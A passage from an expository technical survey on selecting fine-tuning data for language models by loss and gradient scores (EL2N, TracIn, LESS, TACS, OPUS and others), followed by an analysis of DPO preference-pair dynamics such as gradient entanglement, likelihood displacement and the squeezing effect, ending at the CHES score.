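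*DataFlex* (2026), a software framework with many selection methods, provides some evidence on whether the change in an example's loss is a better selection signal than the loss itself. On Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 42.9% when data was chosen during training by current loss, 43.4% when it was chosen by change in loss, and 43.1% when it was chosen at random. On a larger model, the figures were 40.0%, 41.2% and 39.3%. Choosing by change in loss was slightly better than choosing by current loss on both models. A method that kept all the data and weighted each example based on its loss did better than any of these selections, reaching 45.3% on the smaller model and 42.9% on the larger. If the budget allows training on all the data, a developer may do better to use likelihoods to weight examples than to discard some.

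## Ranking examples by their gradients

An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model, whereas its likelihood measures how well the model already predicts it. The gradient's size, or norm, shows how much the example would move the parameters, and its direction determines which other examples the model would get better or worse at. Ranking by size requires no target task and came first, as a way to prune image datasets. The best-known gradient methods for language models use direction.

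### Gradient size

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, worked with image classifiers. Their GraNd score for an example at training step $t$ is the expected norm of its gradient,

$$\chi_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y;\theta_t)\big\|$$

where the expectation covers the randomness of training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the batches. The score rests on a bound. Each example in a batch adds its own gradient to the update, so removing example $j$ changes the rate at which the loss on any other example falls by at most $c\,\|g_j\|$, where $g_j$ is its gradient and $c$ doesn't depend on $j$. An example with a small gradient therefore has little effect on what the model learns about the others at that step. A large gradient doesn't guarantee a large effect, because gradients from different examples can cancel out.

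Computing a separate gradient for every example is expensive, so Paul and colleagues also proposed a stand-in that needs only the model's predictions. For a classifier, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_\theta f_k$$

where $f_k$ is the model's raw score for class $k$, $p_k$ is the probability it gives that class, and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. If the gradients $\nabla_\theta f_k$ have similar norms and lie roughly at right angles to each other, the norm of the whole sum is proportional to the norm of $p-y$. The expected value of $\|p-y\|$ is the EL2N score. The approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs.

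Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the label is the first class, the error vector is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the score is 0.37. If the label is the third class, the error vector is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) and the score is 1.16. The second example gets the same score whether it is an unusual image that the model needs to learn from or an ordinary image with the wrong label.

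Using EL2N scores from early in training, Paul and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. On the harder CIFAR-100, they removed about a quarter with a drop of at most 1%. They averaged the scores over ten training runs, and scores from a single network worked less well. Accuracy fell sharply when they kept only a very small share of the data, probably because a subset of the hardest examples leaves out whole groups of ordinary ones. For subsets this small, the best choice also excluded the highest-scoring examples, and excluding them helped more when some labels were wrong. A developer who ranks by gradient size therefore needs an upper cut-off as well as a lower one.

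The original paper also reported that GraNd worked on randomly initialised networks, before any training. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) confirmed most of the paper's findings but not this one. Kirsch had found a bug in the Flax library, and Paul and colleagues corrected the paper.

In language models, the gradient norm also depends on response length. Developers usually average the loss over a response's tokens, so the gradient is an average of token gradients, which partly cancel when they point in different directions. If all token gradients had the same norm and were at right angles, the gradient of a 10-token response would be about 4.5 times as large as that of a 200-token response. Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, found that norms consistently fell as responses got longer, across checkpoints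 and on four datasets. Keeping the examples with the largest gradients therefore tends to keep short responses. By the same reasoning, selection with a loss that sums over tokens, as DPO's does, should favor long responses.

### From one training step to an influence score

To use direction, a developer needs some held-out examples of what the model should get better at. Let $z$ be a training example and $z'$ a held-out one. For a small change in the parameters, the held-out loss changes by approximately the inner product of its gradient with that change:

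$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1})\approx\ell(z';\theta_t)+\big\langle\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t),\;\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\big\rangle$$

A step of plain gradient descent on $z$ with learning rate $\eta_t$ changes the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$. Substituting this gives

$$\ell(z';\theta_t)-\ell(z';\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\big\langle\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t),\;\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\big\rangle$$

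The drop in held-out loss is thus roughly the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. For a preference pair, $\nabla\ell(z)$ is the gradient of the pair's DPO loss, which combines both responses. The table applies the formula to a two-parameter model with a held-out gradient of (1, 2) and a learning rate of 0.01. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the product of the two norms, so it depends only on the gradients' directions.

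| Training gradient | Norm | Inner product | Predicted change in held-out loss | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.2 | 4 | −0.04 | 0.80 |
| (−2, 1) | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1.4 | −3 | +0.03 | −0.95 |
| (20, −5) | 20.6 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.22 |

The last example has the highest inner product mainly because its gradient is so large. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that such outliers lead to overestimates of influence.

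One step is only a small part of training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which adds up the drops in held-out loss over every step that used $z$. In theory, the influences of all training examples then sum to the total drop in held-out loss. But as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, this holds only for plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which would be far too slow in practice. The practical version uses a few saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$:

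$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\eta_i\,\big\langle\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\;\nabla\ell(z;\theta_i)\big\rangle$$

This assumes that training uses each example once between checkpoints and that the gradients don't change much over that interval. If $z$ and $z'$ are the same example, the inner product is the squared gradient norm. An example's influence on itself is therefore another measure of gradient size, closely related to GraNd.

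Influence functions are an older approach to a different question, namely how the finished model would differ if $z$ had been missing from the training set. Suppose training on $N$ examples has reached a minimum $\hat\theta$ of the average loss. Removing $z$ and retraining would then raise the loss on $z'$ by approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\ell(z';\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

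The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, so it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse adjusts the influence for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter. Suppose the curvature is 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, and the held-out gradient is (1, 1). Training examples with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have an inner product of 1 with it. Including the inverse Hessian changes these products to 0.1 and 10, because removing an example with the same size of gradient moves the second parameter much further than the first.

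For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so nobody can invert it exactly. Fine-tuning also usually stops well before it reaches a minimum. TracIn avoids inverting the Hessian, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints can make its estimates less accurate.

### The LESS algorithm

The TracIn paper used its method to find mislabelled data in a finished run. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to choose fine-tuning data before the main run. This is circular, because an example's influence depends on checkpoints that depend on the data selected. *LESS* avoids the problem with a short warm-up run on randomly chosen data. The algorithm has five steps.

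1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each one. The warm-up uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's own parameters and trains small matrices added to its layers. For Llama-2-7B, the gradient then has less than 2% as many entries as the full model has parameters.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that the Adam optimiser would make for every candidate in the pool, written $\Gamma(z;\theta_i)$. Adam combines the new gradient with a running average of earlier gradients, then divides each entry by the recent typical size of that entry. The warm-up run supplies these averages.
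3. Compress each update to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1. Random projections of this kind approximately preserve inner products. The compressed updates can be stored and used again for other target tasks.
4. Average the compressed gradients of the held-out examples within each subtask, such as one language or one school subject. The held-out side uses ordinary gradients, since the aim is to lower that loss and not to train on it. Then score each candidate against each subtask:

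$$\text{Inf}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\;\Gamma(z;\theta_i)\big)$$

5. Give each candidate its highest score on any subtask, keep the top-scoring 5% of the pool, and train the target model on them.

Here $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$, and $z'$ stands for the subtask's averaged examples. Xia and colleagues chose cosine similarity because, with the inner product, LESS selected far too many short responses and the trained models did markedly worse. Cosine similarity removes this bias, but it also discards real differences in how much two examples would lower the held-out loss.

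The 2024 experiments used a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples, with no obvious examples of the three target tasks. The tasks were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; TyDiQA, questions about passages in nine languages; and BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. The number of held-out examples ranged from nine for TyDiQA to 285 for MMLU. Training on the selected 5% often gave better results than training on the full pool. Data selected with Llama-2-7B also worked for training Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. None of the other selection methods consistently beat random choice.

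In an example from Princeton's post, the target question was in Bengali. Methods based on word overlap or text embeddings mostly chose Bengali examples of other tasks. LESS chose English examples that required finding the answer in a passage, the skill the target question tested.

LESS keeps the highest-scoring examples, so it can select many near-duplicates. Deng, Li and Li (2024), in *Influential Language Data Selection via Gradient Trajectory Pursuit*, showed how severe this problem can be. They selected from 10,000 expert demonstrations for ALFWorld, a text environment in which a language model carries out household tasks. They compared random selection, a version of LESS that uses plain gradients, and their own method, GTP.

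| Examples kept | Random (%) | LESS with plain gradients (%) | GTP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 42.7 | 38.9 | 52.7 |
| 1,000 | 61.3 | 41.6 | 72.1 |
| 2,000 | 80.5 | 43.2 | 82.1 |

Training on all the demonstrations gave 85.6%. Quadrupling the number of examples hardly helped LESS, which suggests that the additional ones were mostly repeats. GTP selects examples together, looking for a small set whose weighted gradients add up to the average gradient of the target data. An example that duplicates one already in the set doesn't bring the sum any closer, so it gets little or no weight. Here the target was the whole pool, which a few similar demonstrations represent especially poorly. Ranking can also select repeats for a narrow task, because nothing in it prevents them.

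### How much the warm-up matters

Nikdan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 random examples to see how quickly gradients stabilise. They saved a checkpoint every ten steps and compared the gradients of 1,000 unseen examples across them. Gradient directions changed a lot in the first steps and then stabilised quickly, so a warm-up is necessary but can be short.

Their selection method, Influence Distillation, assigns a weight to every example in the pool. It starts from a more accurate estimate of the target loss after one training step, which includes curvature. Let $w$ be the vector of weights and $p$ the vector of inner products between each example's gradient and the target gradient. The method minimises

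$$-p^{\top}w+\frac{\eta}{2}\,w^{\top}Qw+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w\|^2$$

where the matrix $Q$ describes how examples interact through the curvature of the target loss. Two examples that push the model in the same sharply curved direction are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. The weights can't be negative and must add up to the number of examples in the pool. The penalty $\lambda$ spreads weight over more examples, and a search finds the value that leaves exactly as many non-zero weights as the budget allows.

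The $Q$ term was negligible at the learning rates used for fine-tuning, so Nikdan and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. This brings the score close to LESS's. They also saved computation by calculating full gradients for only 4,096 random examples and estimating the rest from quickly computed features of the model's early layers. The table shows the average gain in points over random selection on six tasks when selecting 10,000 examples from 200,000. RDS+ is a simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of the texts instead of gradients.

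| Model | RDS+ | Influence Distillation | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +1.85 | +2.30 | +2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.65 | +0.77 | +0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +4.28 | +6.52 | +7.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.28 | +0.18 | 0.00 |

The large gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B came almost entirely from one reading-comprehension test, on which random selection scored 16.5% and Influence Distillation 54.4%. The average gain on the other five tasks was about 0.2 points. Selection made little difference on the two newer 3-billion-parameter models, and RDS+ did better on one of them.

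Gradients that stay stable within one warm-up run may still differ between runs. In *Let the Target Select for Itself*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran LESS six times with the same pool, target examples and scoring rule, changing only the warm-up data. Pairs of runs shared between 7% and 67% of their top 500 examples, with a median of 42%. Models trained on these selections scored from 57.4 to 62.6 on TyDiQA, compared with 62.3 for training on the full pool, so the choice of warm-up data could determine whether LESS beat training on everything. A developer who uses LESS should therefore repeat the warm-up with different data and see how much the selection changes.

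Yang and colleagues' own method, TACS, warms up the model by training it briefly on the held-out target examples instead of the pool. Like DavIR, it then scores each candidate by the share of its loss that disappears, here measured between the first and last saved checkpoints. Unlike DavIR, which fine-tunes on the pool, TACS shows which candidates become easier as the model learns the target task. TACS computes no gradients for the candidates, but the drop in loss still measures gradient direction. As the model takes small steps down the target loss, a candidate's loss falls by the sum of the inner products between its gradient and the target gradient.

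With so few target examples, the warm-up could easily overfit, so Yang and colleagues limit it to low-rank adapters. To choose its length, they split the target examples in two and find the point at which gradients from the two halves agree best, after subtracting their agreement with general instruction data. They test the method on Llama-3.2-3B with four separate instruction pools, and the table gives the averages over the pools.

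| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 |
| Full pool | 54.4 | 52.0 | 47.3 |
| Random subset | 55.7 | 48.1 | 47.4 |
| LESS | 55.7 | 59.7 | 47.6 |
| TACS | 56.1 | 60.9 | 47.9 |

On TyDiQA, both gradient methods beat random selection by more than 11 points. On MMLU and BBH, they were within half a point of it, and no training set brought the average up to the base model's score. Influence scores are therefore most useful when the model still has to learn the target task and the pool contains relevant examples. Fine-tuning on these pools did not help on two of the three tasks, which a comparison with only a random subset would not have shown.

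TACS also clearly outperformed LESS and TracIn when Yang and colleagues gave random labels to 40% of CIFAR-10. The warm-up training for LESS and TracIn had included the corrupted examples. However, TACS relies on a small target set, and any errors or biases in those few examples affect the entire selection.

### Selecting again as the model trains

The methods so far select the data once. In pretraining, runs are so long that gradients can change considerably after any warm-up. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, therefore score a fresh group of candidates at every training step, using the current model and the current state of its optimiser. The main part of the score is

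$$s_t(z)=\big\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(\theta_t),\;P_t\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\big\rangle$$

where $P_t$ is the transformation that the optimiser applies to a gradient before it moves the parameters. For plain gradient descent, $P_t$ changes nothing, and the score is the inner product in TracIn. For AdamW, a common variant of Adam, it rescales each entry separately. For Muon, a newer optimiser that works on whole weight matrices, it also mixes entries together.

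The rescaling can reverse a ranking. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1) and the recent typical sizes of the two entries are 10 and 0.1. A candidate with gradient (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 with the target, and a candidate with gradient (0, 0.1) has an inner product of 0.1. Dividing each entry by its typical size gives updates of (0.1, 0) and (0, 1), so the scores become 0.1 and 1. LESS already corrects for Adam, but it uses averages from its warm-up run. Wang and colleagues use averages from the run in progress and hold them fixed while comparing candidates.

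OPUS draws candidates at random, with probabilities that rise with their scores, and penalises those that resemble examples already drawn in the same step. When Wang and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 XL on web text, OPUS beat random selection by an average of 2.2% over ten benchmarks. Models trained on 30 billion tokens selected this way also beat models trained on 200 billion unselected tokens. Wang and colleagues retrieved the target examples from the pretraining text for their similarity to benchmarks, so some of the gain may be specific to those benchmarks.

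*GRACE* (Tang, Li and Chen, 2026) selects a coreset, a small subset meant to stand in for the whole pool, and updates it at intervals during fine-tuning. It has no target task and uses gradient size instead of direction. Its importance score is EL2N applied to every token in an example, and a second score rewards subsets that contain a close match for every example in the pool. *GRACE* builds the coreset greedily, adding whichever example most improves a weighted sum of the two scores.

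Tang and colleagues argue that a very high importance score may indicate noise or a wrong label, and that a model with few training steps gains little from its hardest examples. GRACE therefore favours examples with middling scores. The preferred score shifts towards harder examples when the budget is large and easier ones when it is small. This preference comes from experience more than from the paper's theory. The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on how far the subset's gradients can be from the pool's, and that limit is lowest when the selected examples have small gradients.

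After each interval, GRACE rescores a sample of recently used examples. If their scores have changed enough, it recomputes the scores of a limited number of examples and passes the changes on to similar ones. Tang and colleagues compared it with other methods on MathInstruct, allowing each 10% of the usual training steps. GRACE had the best average for Phi-2, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on tests related to the training data and on others. Recomputing an older score before every epoch did not reliably improve on computing it once, and sometimes made the results worse, so refreshing the selection alone is unlikely to explain GRACE's advantage.

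### Learning a selector from one-step updates

*Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a training step directly. Despite its name, it selects ordinary supervised fine-tuning data, with one response per prompt, rather than preference pairs. It uses DPO's loss to train the selector.

The procedure begins with a small, varied sample of the pool. Sun and colleagues take a batch from this sample, record the loss on each example, make one temporary update on the whole batch and record the losses again. They then discard the update and start the next batch from the original model. An example's gain is $\log(\ell_{\text{before}}/\ell_{\text{after}})$, so it is larger when the loss falls by a larger share. Within each batch, the example with the higher gain becomes the "chosen" one and the other the "rejected" one. A small network learns to predict these comparisons from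 text and image embeddings, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(z_w)-r(z_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the network's score, and $z_w$ and $z_l$ are two training examples with different prompts. This is the DPO loss with a reference model that treats all examples equally, which makes the reference terms cancel. The network can then score the rest of the pool without any further updates to the large model.

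The first-order formula shows what the gain contains. With plain gradient descent on a batch of $b$ examples, the loss on example $i$ falls by approximately

$$\frac{\eta}{b}\Big(\|g_i\|^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\langle g_i,g_j\rangle\Big)$$

The first term is the example's influence on itself and the second is the help it gets from the rest of the batch. The formula includes no held-out task, so a high gain means the model learns the example easily, but doesn't show that the example improves the model at anything else. Sun and colleagues compensate by combining the gain with a quality rating from another model and a reward for diversity when they make the final selection, and using all three worked best.

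The experiments used two collections of image-and-text data. On Vision-Flan, which covers general instructions, models trained on 5%, 10% and 15% of the data reached 100.8%, 102.6% and 102.7% of the full-data performance, the best results at every budget. On LLaVA-CoT, a reasoning dataset, the figures were 102.7%, 103.9% and 101.3%. EL2N, a simple measure of prediction error from 2021, did better there at the 15% budget, reaching 102.5%, so it is still worth including as a baseline.

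Sun and colleagues also found that measuring gains on the original model worked better than measuring them after training on 5% of the data. LESS did worse without a warm-up, but the two methods use the model for different purposes. LESS needs checkpoints that resemble later stages of training, while Data-DPO measures what the model is ready to learn at the start, which even a short warm-up can change.

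### Separating the representation from the selection rule

Because these methods differ in several ways at once, comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits each method into two parts. The representation is the information recorded about each example, such as its losses over training, gradients or hidden states (the model's internal description of the text). The selection rule uses this information to favour difficult examples, varied examples or examples relevant to a target task. The paper combines three representations with three rules and trains more than 1,200 models.

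A simplified classifier with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, shows why gradients might be the best representation. Let $h$ be an example's hidden state, $w$ the weights of the final layer, and $m=y\,w^{\top}h$ a measure of how far the example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. The gradient for the final layer is

$$-\frac{y\,h}{1+e^{m}}$$

An example's gradient contains the hidden state, the label and the distance from the boundary. The divisor shrinks the gradient almost to zero for examples that the model classifies correctly and confidently. At $m=4$, the factor multiplying $h$ is 0.02, compared with 0.5 at the boundary. Easy examples therefore have similar gradients, and a selection rule that favors variety treats them as redundant. Two similar texts with opposite labels have nearly opposite gradients, although their hidden states are almost the same. Losses reflect only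 the distance from the boundary, and hidden states include neither the label nor that distance.

The experiments supported this analysis. Du and colleagues used each combination of representation and rule to select 30% of a hate-speech dataset, so two random selections would share 30% of their examples. With gradients, the difficulty rule and the relevance rule made selections that shared 79% of their examples. The difficulty rule's selections from gradients and from hidden states shared only 26%. The choice of representation thus affected the selection more than the choice of rule did.

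Gradient-based methods were competitive on most tasks, while methods based on hidden states did about as well as random selection or worse. No rule was best in every setting. Selecting for relevance worked best when the test data differed substantially from the training data. Selecting for difficulty worked well only with at least 30% of the data. With less, models trained on examples with low confidence or high self-influence did about as well as a trivial predictor, which matches the failures at small budgets on WinoGrande and CIFAR-10.

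LESS did poorly on the hate-speech data, where only 10% of the examples were hateful. Examples with the same label have similar gradients, so with a mostly non-hateful target set, LESS selected mostly non-hateful training examples. It selected hardly any hateful ones until the budget reached 90% of the pool. LESS performed well on such imbalanced data only after Du and colleagues made it keep the original proportion of labels.

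These were small models fine-tuned for single tasks, including classification and dialogue summarisation. The poor results for hidden states may not carry over to general instruction data, where RDS+, which uses hidden states, was competitive with Influence Distillation. The finding about difficulty should be more general, since it follows from the geometry of the selection rule.

The prototypicality rule groups examples into clusters and keeps those farthest from the cluster centres, on the assumption that unusual examples are difficult. Suppose the decision boundary is at 0 and a cluster of correctly classified examples is centred at 2. An example at 0.5 is close to the boundary and hard to classify, but only 1.5 from the centre. An example at 5 is 3 from the centre, so the rule selects it over the example at 0.5, even though the model classifies it confidently. When Du and colleagues applied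 the rule to the hidden states of 600 artificial data points, it mostly selected correctly classified points far from the boundary. When they applied it to the losses of the same points, it selected points near the boundary.

On the language tasks, prototypicality with hidden states and selection by low confidence are both meant to find difficult examples, yet their choices overlapped little more than random selections would. Before training, a developer can check whether a rule has found difficult examples by comparing the losses of the kept and dropped examples. If the supposedly difficult examples have the lower losses, the rule has selected easy ones.

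## Why a preference pair cannot be scored as two separate examples

Likelihood and gradient scores usually rate one response at a time, but DPO trains on the chosen and rejected responses together, moving the parameters along the difference between their gradients. Adding the two responses' separate scores does not measure this difference, which can be small when both gradients are large. Following it can also make the chosen response less likely even as the loss falls.

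### The gradient of a pair

Apart from its sign, DPO's gradient for a pair is the pair's weight times $g_w-g_l$, the difference between the two responses' log-likelihood gradients. The squared norm of this difference is

$$\|g_w-g_l\|^2=\|g_w\|^2+\|g_l\|^2-2\,\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$$

Scoring the responses separately leaves out the last term. The table shows what this does to two pairs in a model with two parameters.

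| Pair | Chosen gradient | Rejected gradient | Sum of norms | Difference | Norm of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (3, 3) | 9.24 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 2 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

Pair A has a much larger sum of gradient norms, but with equal weights, pair B moves the parameters 41% further. The gradients of A's two responses both have size 3 in the first parameter, so they cancel there, and they mostly cancel in the second parameter too. Two long answers that share most of their text can behave like pair A because much of each gradient comes from the shared text.

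Let $h$ be the direction in parameter space that lowers the held-out loss fastest. Then $\langle h,\,g_w-g_l\rangle=\langle h,g_w\rangle-\langle h,g_l\rangle$, so a developer can compute the inner product for each response separately and subtract the rejected response's from the chosen one's. Cosine similarity, which LESS uses, doesn't split this way. If $h$ is (0, 1), the cosines for pair A's two responses are 0.80 and 0.71, a difference of 0.09, but the cosine for the pair is 1. The pair's weight doesn't split either, because it depends on the margin, which depends on both responses.

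### When training makes the chosen response less likely

A DPO step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $C\,(g_w-g_l)$, where $C=\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. As with influence scores, each response's log-likelihood then changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with that movement. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write the two changes as

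$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\,\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The chosen response becomes less likely when $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle>\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the rejected gradient to be longer than the chosen one and to point in a similar direction. Subtracting the change in the rejected response's log-likelihood from the change in the chosen response's gives $C\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which can't be negative. The gap between the two log-likelihoods and DPO's margin therefore grow even when the chosen response becomes less likely.

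The next table adds a third pair, C, with a chosen gradient of (1, 0) and a rejected gradient of (2, 1). Changes are in units of $C$.

| Pair | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| B | 0 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| C | 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |

Only training on pair B makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected response less likely. Training on pair A makes both responses more likely, and training on pair C makes both less likely. Pairs B and C have gradient differences of the same length and widen the margin between the two responses equally, so neither the size of the pair's gradient nor the growth of its margin can distinguish B from C.

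Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. In their experiments, the rejected gradient often had the larger norm, which makes the outcome in pair C more likely. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods both tended to fall.

### Why shared text entangles the gradients

Yuan and colleagues use a simplified model to work out how a DPO step changes the probability of each token in the chosen response. In one case, the two responses are identical except for one token in the middle. Tokens before the difference keep the same probability because the gradients from the two responses cancel. The differing token becomes more likely, but every token after it becomes less likely, so a longer shared ending means a larger total drop across those later tokens.

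The last result follows from assuming that the model predicts the shared ending slightly more confidently after the chosen token than after the rejected one. DPO pushes the ending's probability up after the chosen token and down after the rejected one, although the two contexts are almost identical. Less confident predictions have larger gradients, so the downward push is stronger.

To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. The responses were either just "Positive" and "Negative", or those words followed by a shared ending of one or several words. The chosen response became more likely only in the one-word version. With a shared ending it became less likely, and the drop was larger when the ending was longer. Gradients for the two sentiment words pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words had a cosine similarity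 close to 1.

This suggests avoiding pairs that differ by only a few tokens, although such pairs can also provide the most precise training signal, for instance when two solutions to a problem differ in one wrong step.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement when the average log-likelihood of chosen responses falls while the preference loss improves. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so when chosen responses become less likely, others must become more likely. Displacement is benign if those other responses are as good as the chosen one, such as rewordings of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

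The chosen response's probability can also fall when the two responses don't share a long ending. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. The prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement. In the main experiments, the chosen token's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96 at some point in training.

When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability on average. By step 25, nearly all the probability was on "no" with a space in front, which is a separate token with the same meaning. A developer who tested only the final checkpoint would have missed the stage when the model often gave the opposite answer.

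In its last layer, the model compares its hidden state for the text so far with each token's unembedding vector, and the tokens that match best get the highest probabilities. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding vector minus the rejected token's. Other tokens gain probability if their vectors point in that direction.

If one coordinate of these vectors ran from negative to positive answers, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, subtracting "Never" from "No" would give +1, which points towards "Yes". The subtraction cancels the negative meaning that the two responses share, so the difference need not resemble the chosen response. Razin and colleagues measured this difference in the real models. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, its component along the vector for "No" had a length of 0.16, and its component at right angles to that vector had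 a length of 3.14.

There is also a reason to expect some displacement from ordinary data. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument from later work by Rafailov and colleagues, based on the average log-likelihood ratio $\rho$ over responses drawn from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho(y)\big]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the right measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero only if they are the same. If the chosen responses resemble the reference model's own outputs, as they should after fine-tuning on them, any change to the policy lowers their average log-likelihood. This can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had not been fine-tuned this way.

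### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give another explanation of where the probability goes. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely response mostly shifts probability to whichever response was most likely beforehand, which also gains at the expense of all the others. They call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why running DPO for too long on responses from other models makes even the desired outputs less likely.

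The effect comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. A gradient step that reduces the log-likelihood of response $l$ lowers $l$'s raw score and raises each other response's score in proportion to its own current probability. Suppose there are four possible responses and the step size is 1.

| Response | Before (%) | After pushing down the 1% response (%) | After pushing down the 70% response (%) |
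|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 79.4 | 58.2 |
| Second | 25 | 18.1 | 36.0 |
| Third | 4 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Pushing down the least likely response lowers its probability by less than one percentage point but raises the top response's by more than nine, with most of that gain coming from the second most likely response. Pushing down the top response raises the probability of all the others. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to rejected responses that are already unlikely. The loss on such a pair is small, but DPO's weight often doesn't shrink enough to suppress the rejected response's gradient. Pairs with implausible rejected responses can therefore harm the model even though it seems to have learned them.

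If the chosen response is not the model's most probable output, squeezing can lower its probability along with the rejected one's. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* uses squeezing to explain where DPO moves probability in code models. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), squeezing also makes models more likely to repeat themselves.

The table shows only the push on the rejected response, but DPO pushes the chosen one up at the same time. For one-token responses with a fixed hidden state, the indirect effects of the two pushes cancel exactly, leaving the chosen score higher and the rejected score lower. If the second response is chosen and the fourth is rejected, the full DPO step raises the second's probability from 25% to 48%. Ren and Sutherland analysed this setting, and Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen response can never become less likely in it,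 so squeezing alone doesn't explain displacement.

The cancellation fails in real models, where training also changes the hidden states. In longer responses, the chosen and rejected tokens also follow different text after the first difference, so the indirect effects no longer match. Squeezing can then contribute to displacement, but the similarity of the two responses matters as well. Some later work, such as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, treats "squeezing" and "displacement" as synonyms. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) separates three patterns: both responses becoming less likely, probability concentrating on a few confident outputs, and already unlikely responses losing a disproportionate share of their probability.

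### The CHES score

Computing two full gradients for every pair is expensive, so Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure of how much a pair will cause displacement. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, uses only hidden states. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

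$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

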